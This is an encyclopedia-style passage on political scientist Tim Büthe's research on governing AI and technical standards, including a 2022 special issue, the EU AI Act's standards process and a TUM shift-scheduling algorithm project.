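From 2019 to 2021, Büthe returned to research on standards in the project TRIGGER ("Trends in Global Governance and Europe's Role"). The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme funded it with about €2.5 million. Büthe led the project with Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, in a consortium with 13 other research institutions.

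TUM received about €133,000 for a project on how standards govern information and communications technology. Büthe had written about the history of the IEC, but his survey with Mattli had not covered information technology, where companies can often bypass national delegations. The TRIGGER grant also supported Nora von Ingersleben-Seip's doctoral research in Munich on technology governance and the regulatory state.

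## Work on governing artificial intelligence, 2020 to 2026

In February 2020, Büthe held a three-day workshop on new technologies, market competition and public policy with Nora von Ingersleben-Seip, Zlatina Georgieva and the economist Hanna Hottenrott. They met at Raitenhaslach, a TUM conference venue. The workshop led to a special issue of the *Journal of European Public Policy* on the governance of AI, published in November 2022. Büthe was its corresponding editor. The other editors were von Ingersleben-Seip, the legal scholar Christian Djeffal, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge and the sociologist Sabine Maasen.

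In one of the issue's five articles, Graeme Auld and three co-authors applied research on private regulation, including *The New Global Rulers*, to AI. They found that companies and civil society groups first wrote ethical standards for AI partly to keep governments from making rules. More recently, many had begun to contribute proposals to government rule-making instead.

The five editors made a broader argument in the introduction they wrote together, subtitled "attempting to herd cats?". Apart from a few notes that name Büthe, the introduction does not show who contributed which idea.

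### A technology that learns

In *Governing AI*, Büthe, Djeffal and colleagues (2022) defined AI as systems that take in information from their surroundings, relate it to stored data and carry out tasks without constant human intervention. Such systems can learn, so they can support or even improve on human decisions. But Büthe and his co-editors thought AI could so far do this only for "well-specified" tasks, though some might be complex.

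The definition matters because people's legal rights can depend on it. In August and September 2022, German works council representatives, who speak for employees within companies, told Büthe that employers' associations wanted a narrower definition in the draft of the EU's AI Act. Employees' rights would then have covered only the machine learning components of a system. If a company's hiring software used machine learning to score applications and then applied fixed rules to reject some of them, employees could have demanded information about the scoring but not about the rules.

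Laws usually lag behind new technologies. A legislature may take years to regulate drones, and by then manufacturers will have new models, but a drone does not redesign itself after it leaves the factory. Büthe and colleagues argued that AI is harder to govern because it learns and adapts on its own, increasingly faster than people can. They compared governing it to herding cats, which have minds of their own.

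The comparison fits some systems better than others. Most large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn during training and do not change themselves while people use them, but their developers change them often. Ball (2025) wrote in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers were updating their models almost every week. A regulator who has tested one version may therefore know fairly little about the next, even if the model learns nothing on its own.

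### Explanations and advice

Büthe and colleagues thought that some people expect too much from "explainable AI", which many hope will make the technology easier to govern. Experts can often explain how an algorithm works in principle and can sometimes reconstruct how it reached a particular result. A bank could do this for a small sample of rejected loan applications as quality control, but doing it for all of them would be too expensive.

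Büthe and colleagues considered it unrealistic to expect experts to understand an algorithm well enough to predict its results, which is what some people mean by "explainable". Their reasons were that many algorithms do not reach the same result every time and that a small change in the data can change the answer. Requiring a person to follow every step in real time before approving a recommendation, as others want, would slow the system to human speed and remove much of the reason for using it.

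People may not need this much explanation. Most of us don't know how our water supply works, and we leave it to experts as long as someone is accountable when it fails. An experiment by Sönke Ehret in the special issue provides some evidence that people can see AI the same way. Ehret asked people in five countries to compare pairs of algorithms and choose which one to prohibit. In Chile, China, Germany and India, it made no significant difference whether everyone could understand an algorithm or only experts could. Only the British clearly preferred algorithms that were easy to explain. However, the samples were fairly small and contained too many young and highly educated people, who may be more willing than others to trust experts.

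Another common safeguard is to let AI give advice while a person makes the decision. Büthe and colleagues warned that the person may then rely on the advice too much. They took an example from the political scientist Robert Jervis. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, the United States required new oil tankers that used its ports to have double hulls. Shipping companies or their captains responded to the extra protection by going faster and taking more risks, which cancelled out most of the expected environmental benefit. Similarly, a doctor who assumes that the software has accounted for everything may take risks she would otherwise avoid.

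This is a plausible worry, but we can't tell from the tanker example how large the effect is for AI. The size probably depends on what people gain by being less careful. The shipping companies saved time, and so would a doctor with a full waiting room. A doctor who had to justify each decision to a colleague would have less to gain.

### Should regulators govern the technology or its uses?

The introduction's main proposal is to govern how people and organisations use AI, and to punish abuses, instead of governing the technology itself. Büthe and colleagues presented this as an idea for future research.

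Büthe and colleagues used health data as an example. Many countries strictly limit who may collect and combine medical records, partly because an insurer could use AI to predict who will fall ill and refuse to cover them. But these limits slow research on rare diseases and make it harder to detect epidemics early. They suggested that it might be better to loosen the limits and instead prohibit insurers from refusing to cover people, and employers from refusing to hire them, because of their health. Governments might also subsidise insurance for people at high risk.

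The proposal works fairly well for insurance, because a country has a limited number of insurers and a regulator can check whether they turn away sick people. A ban on the abuse would also cover cases that limits on medical records miss, such as an insurer that estimates people's health from their shopping. But the ban would be much harder to enforce in hiring, because rejected applicants rarely learn the real reason and an employer can easily give another one. Some harm also occurs without any later decision, such as the loss of privacy when someone's psychiatric records leak, and a ban on discrimination does not undo it. The example is therefore a better argument for adding rules on use than for removing the rules on data.

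Rules on use also require lawmakers to know which uses to worry about. *A new framework for global data regulation* (2023) warns that rules tied to the intended use of data and models can miss effects outside that use. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that such rules may take effect only after the harm, as happened with deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). Governments are also unlikely to forbid abuses they want to commit, and the paper points out that they are likely to commit some, such as censorship.

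Ball did not oppose rules on use but argued that they can easily become onerous and that even good ones are not enough for the most advanced AI. Only the developer can take primary responsibility for some precautions, such as making a model resist attempts to bypass its safeguards or giving it to the government for testing before release. A law against cyberattacks does little to deter a criminal who expects not to be caught, but a model that refuses to help might stop the attack. Ball therefore proposed focusing on the companies that develop such models.

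Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, came closer to the 2022 proposal. They pointed out that the same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and program computers, and that each use has different risks. These uses mostly share technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, which are a poor guide to the harm it might do. This is a good reason not to rely on technical thresholds alone, but a weaker reason to leave models unregulated, because some dangerous abilities are present in the model before anyone has chosen a use for it.

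The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems into four classes of risk, largely by their use, and sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. If a company builds hiring software on another company's language model, the software has to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, and the model's provider has its own obligations.

When Büthe and colleagues wrote their introduction, the Act was still a proposal from April 2021, and OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, which came out less than four weeks after the introduction appeared. The assumption that AI could handle only well-specified tasks soon became outdated. As Wang and colleagues noted, people can use GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, for conversation, complex reasoning and programming without changing the underlying model. In another article in the special issue, Mark Nitzberg and John Zysman had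 considered it premature to worry about governing AI that matches general human intelligence. By 2025, Ball expected the most advanced systems to soon match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks.

These changes complicate the proposal to govern uses. Lawmakers can consider what happens if someone abuses a system with one task, but they cannot list all the tasks of a general-purpose model in advance, so rules on use will have gaps.

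### The standards behind the AI Act

In May 2023, the European Commission finalised its request for the standards that the AI Act relies on. The request covers ten areas, including data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The work falls mainly to CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies of the kind Büthe had studied with Mattli. After they finish a standard, consultants usually check whether it meets the law's requirements. The EU can then cite it in its Official Journal, which leads authorities to presume that a developer who follows the standard complies with the part of the law that the standard covers.

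The work is taking a long time. Hennessy and Mügge reported in *European standardization in flux* that on 1 November 2025 the responsible committee had 40 standards projects complete or in progress, 31 of them for standards that would support EU law. The committee had more than 1,000 experts. The Commission hoped to have the standards ready when the Act applied in full in 2027, but Hennessy and Mügge's article, published in June 2026, still described the standards for high-risk systems as "yet to be detailed".

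Some of the questions before the committee are as much political as technical. One project deals with bias. Engineers can measure how much more often hiring software rejects women than similarly qualified men, but their expertise does not tell them how large a difference is acceptable. It therefore matters who is on the committee. Furendal writes in *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* that more than half of its members represent corporate interests, including Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei, an imbalance that Büthe and Mattli had expected.

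Governments had played little part in the standard-setting that Büthe and Mattli studied, but the Commission has joined working group discussions on AI, especially about fundamental rights. Hennessy and Mügge considered this exceptional and warned that such interference could damage the legitimacy of European standard-setting. Their evidence comes from documents and off-the-record conversations, so other researchers will find it hard to check.

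Büthe had become less optimistic about public participation. The last chapter of *The New Global Rulers* had suggested that modest public funding might be enough to sustain it. In 2022, Büthe and colleagues cited that chapter as an example of optimism, but pointed to newer research that found participation much harder to sustain in complex and fast-changing fields, even with some funding. They also cited a German study in which most citizens felt they did not understand AI well enough.

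Governments could instead use surveys such as Ehret's to find out what citizens want, and then act on it. This requires much less of citizens but also gives them less influence. A committee could learn from a survey that people dislike biased software, but not easily which of several ways of measuring bias they would choose.

### Cooperation between experts and between governments

Büthe and colleagues wrote that technical experts from rival countries, including the United States and China, were developing AI standards together in international bodies, while their governments were much less willing to agree on rules, especially about ethics. In 2021, the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, adopted an agreement on the ethics of AI, but the United States was not a party to it. Büthe and colleagues doubted that private bodies could achieve much global governance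 without governments to enforce it.

They also considered what might happen if the digital world split into American and Chinese blocs, and perhaps a European one. The blocs might keep the same technical infrastructure but have very different applications and content. Chinese and European phones could then still exchange data, but their chatbots might follow different rules about what they could say.

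Büthe also wrote about this possibility on his own, in a chapter titled *De-Globalisierung in der Standardisierung und Governance digitaler Technologien?* ("De-globalisation in the standardisation and governance of digital technologies?") (Büthe 2022). The introduction to the special issue cites a 2022 work by Büthe, probably this chapter, in noting that algorithms cross borders as easily as other digital goods. If they do, they will be hard to control through national rules alone.

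To explain why experts cooperate more than governments, von Ingersleben-Seip (2023) argued in *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* that cooperation depends on who belongs to an organisation, which issues it works on and what "games" its members play, in the sense of game theory. In Mattli and Büthe's plug example, both sides gain from agreeing. But if one government wants to use facial recognition to monitor protesters and another wants to ban this, each may prefer no agreement to the other's rule.

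Von Ingersleben-Seip called the empirical analysis preliminary, and the three factors are hard to separate. In technical bodies, engineers discuss technical issues, while in international organisations, governments discuss ethics. If cooperation is easier in the technical bodies, the reason could be either the people or the subject. Standards on bias may help to separate the two, because they put an ethical question before technical experts. There will probably be more such cases. ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union have since issued a joint Seoul Statement on AI standards. ITPro's *Technical standards bodies hope to deliver AI success with ethical development practices* quotes ISO's president as saying that they must systematically consider human rights in their work.

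Governments have also made some progress. The Ludwig Boltzmann Institute of Fundamental and Human Rights' *Roundtable "AI Governance in a Fragmented Landscape"* (2026) lists the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights and the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024 among the most important developments. The convention binds only states that ratify it, and the compact is not legally binding. A UN convention on AI, data and human rights was still a draft in May 2026, when Lütge and others held a meeting in Munich on global rules for AI. According to IEAI's *AI Governance in a Fragmented Landscape* (2026), a central question at the meeting was how to build consensus in an increasingly divided world. So far, this is close to what Büthe and colleagues expected in 2022, when they found it hard to imagine meaningful agreements beyond fairly small groups of countries.

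### Shift schedules that consider workers' preferences

Büthe and Johannes Fottner, a professor of logistics at TUM, also led a project to design AI software that assigns workers to shifts and tasks. The philosopher Charlotte Unruh and the engineer Charlotte Haid did much of the research, and TUM's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence funded it. TUM's *Human Preference-Aware Optimization System (HPAO)* explains that companies mostly use such AI to increase efficiency or profit, which can leave workers with more stress and less autonomy. The project instead tried to make workers' preferences the goal.

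In *Accommodating Employee Preferences in Algorithmic Worker-Workplace Allocation*, Haid, Stohrer and colleagues (2022) began with a short questionnaire. In their example, a logistics planner answers four questions about the work she prefers and divides 100 points among them by importance. She gives 40 points to strategic planning, 25 to working with people outside the company, 20 to travelling rarely and 15 to coordinating rather than analysing data. A job that meets only her preferences for strategic planning and little travel scores 60.

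The algorithm then looks for the schedule with the highest total score, which is the sum of *x* × *p* over all employees, shifts and jobs. *p* is an employee's score for a job, and *x* is 1 if she does that job in that shift and 0 otherwise. The schedule also has to respect working hours, absences and qualifications. The method, constraint programming, rules out impossible schedules first, leaving fewer to search. It found the best schedule for 100 employees in about a minute on average.

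The assignment with the highest total score can be unfair. Suppose Anna scores one job 100 and Ben scores it 90, and both score the only other job 0. The total is always higher if Anna gets the first job, so Ben could get the other every week. The algorithm considers how much workers want to rotate between jobs, which may help, but it treats this as a goal, not a strict requirement. Haid and colleagues planned to work on fairness next and to test the system in realistic industrial conditions.

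In *Algorithmic Scheduling in Industry* (2022), Unruh, Haid and colleagues wanted the software to suggest several schedules and a manager to choose one. The manager should be able to change it and deal with complaints, and workers should help set the rules. These safeguards are sensible, but the special issue's warning about advice applies here too, because a manager who has to schedule 100 people may simply accept the first suggestion.

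In *Human Autonomy in Algorithmic Management* (2022), Unruh, Haid and colleagues developed a framework for autonomy, which they understood as workers' control over their day-to-day tasks. They saw both risks and opportunities in algorithms that make or support managers' decisions. A system that considers workers' preferences might give them more autonomy than one that doesn't.

Unruh later stressed that this is not enough. In *Can worker preferences be encoded in algorithmic management tools?* (2024), an article for the Institute for the Future of Work, she gave the example of a worker who cares most about when she works but can only state preferences about tasks. The 2022 formula has this limitation because a worker's score for a job is the same in every shift. Unruh added that workers may also lose autonomy if they have no say in whether their employer uses the algorithm. She still described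 the system as a prototype.

### Publications since 2022

Büthe seems to have published little on AI since 2022. The five most recent publications that TUM lists for him date from 2023 to December 2025, and none is about AI. Three are about the COVID-19 pandemic, one explains a method for comparing countries, and one tracks development banks' investments in electricity generation. The Bavarian Academy's list, which runs to mid-2024, includes publications on AI only from 2021 and 2022, but it omits at least two of his works from 2022 and may also omit later ones.

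He may return to the subject in his current work. Since January 2026, he has been one of 20 researchers leading TransforM, a Munich research centre on new technologies and social change. Hottenrott, who helped organise the Raitenhaslach workshop, is one of the centre's two deputy heads.
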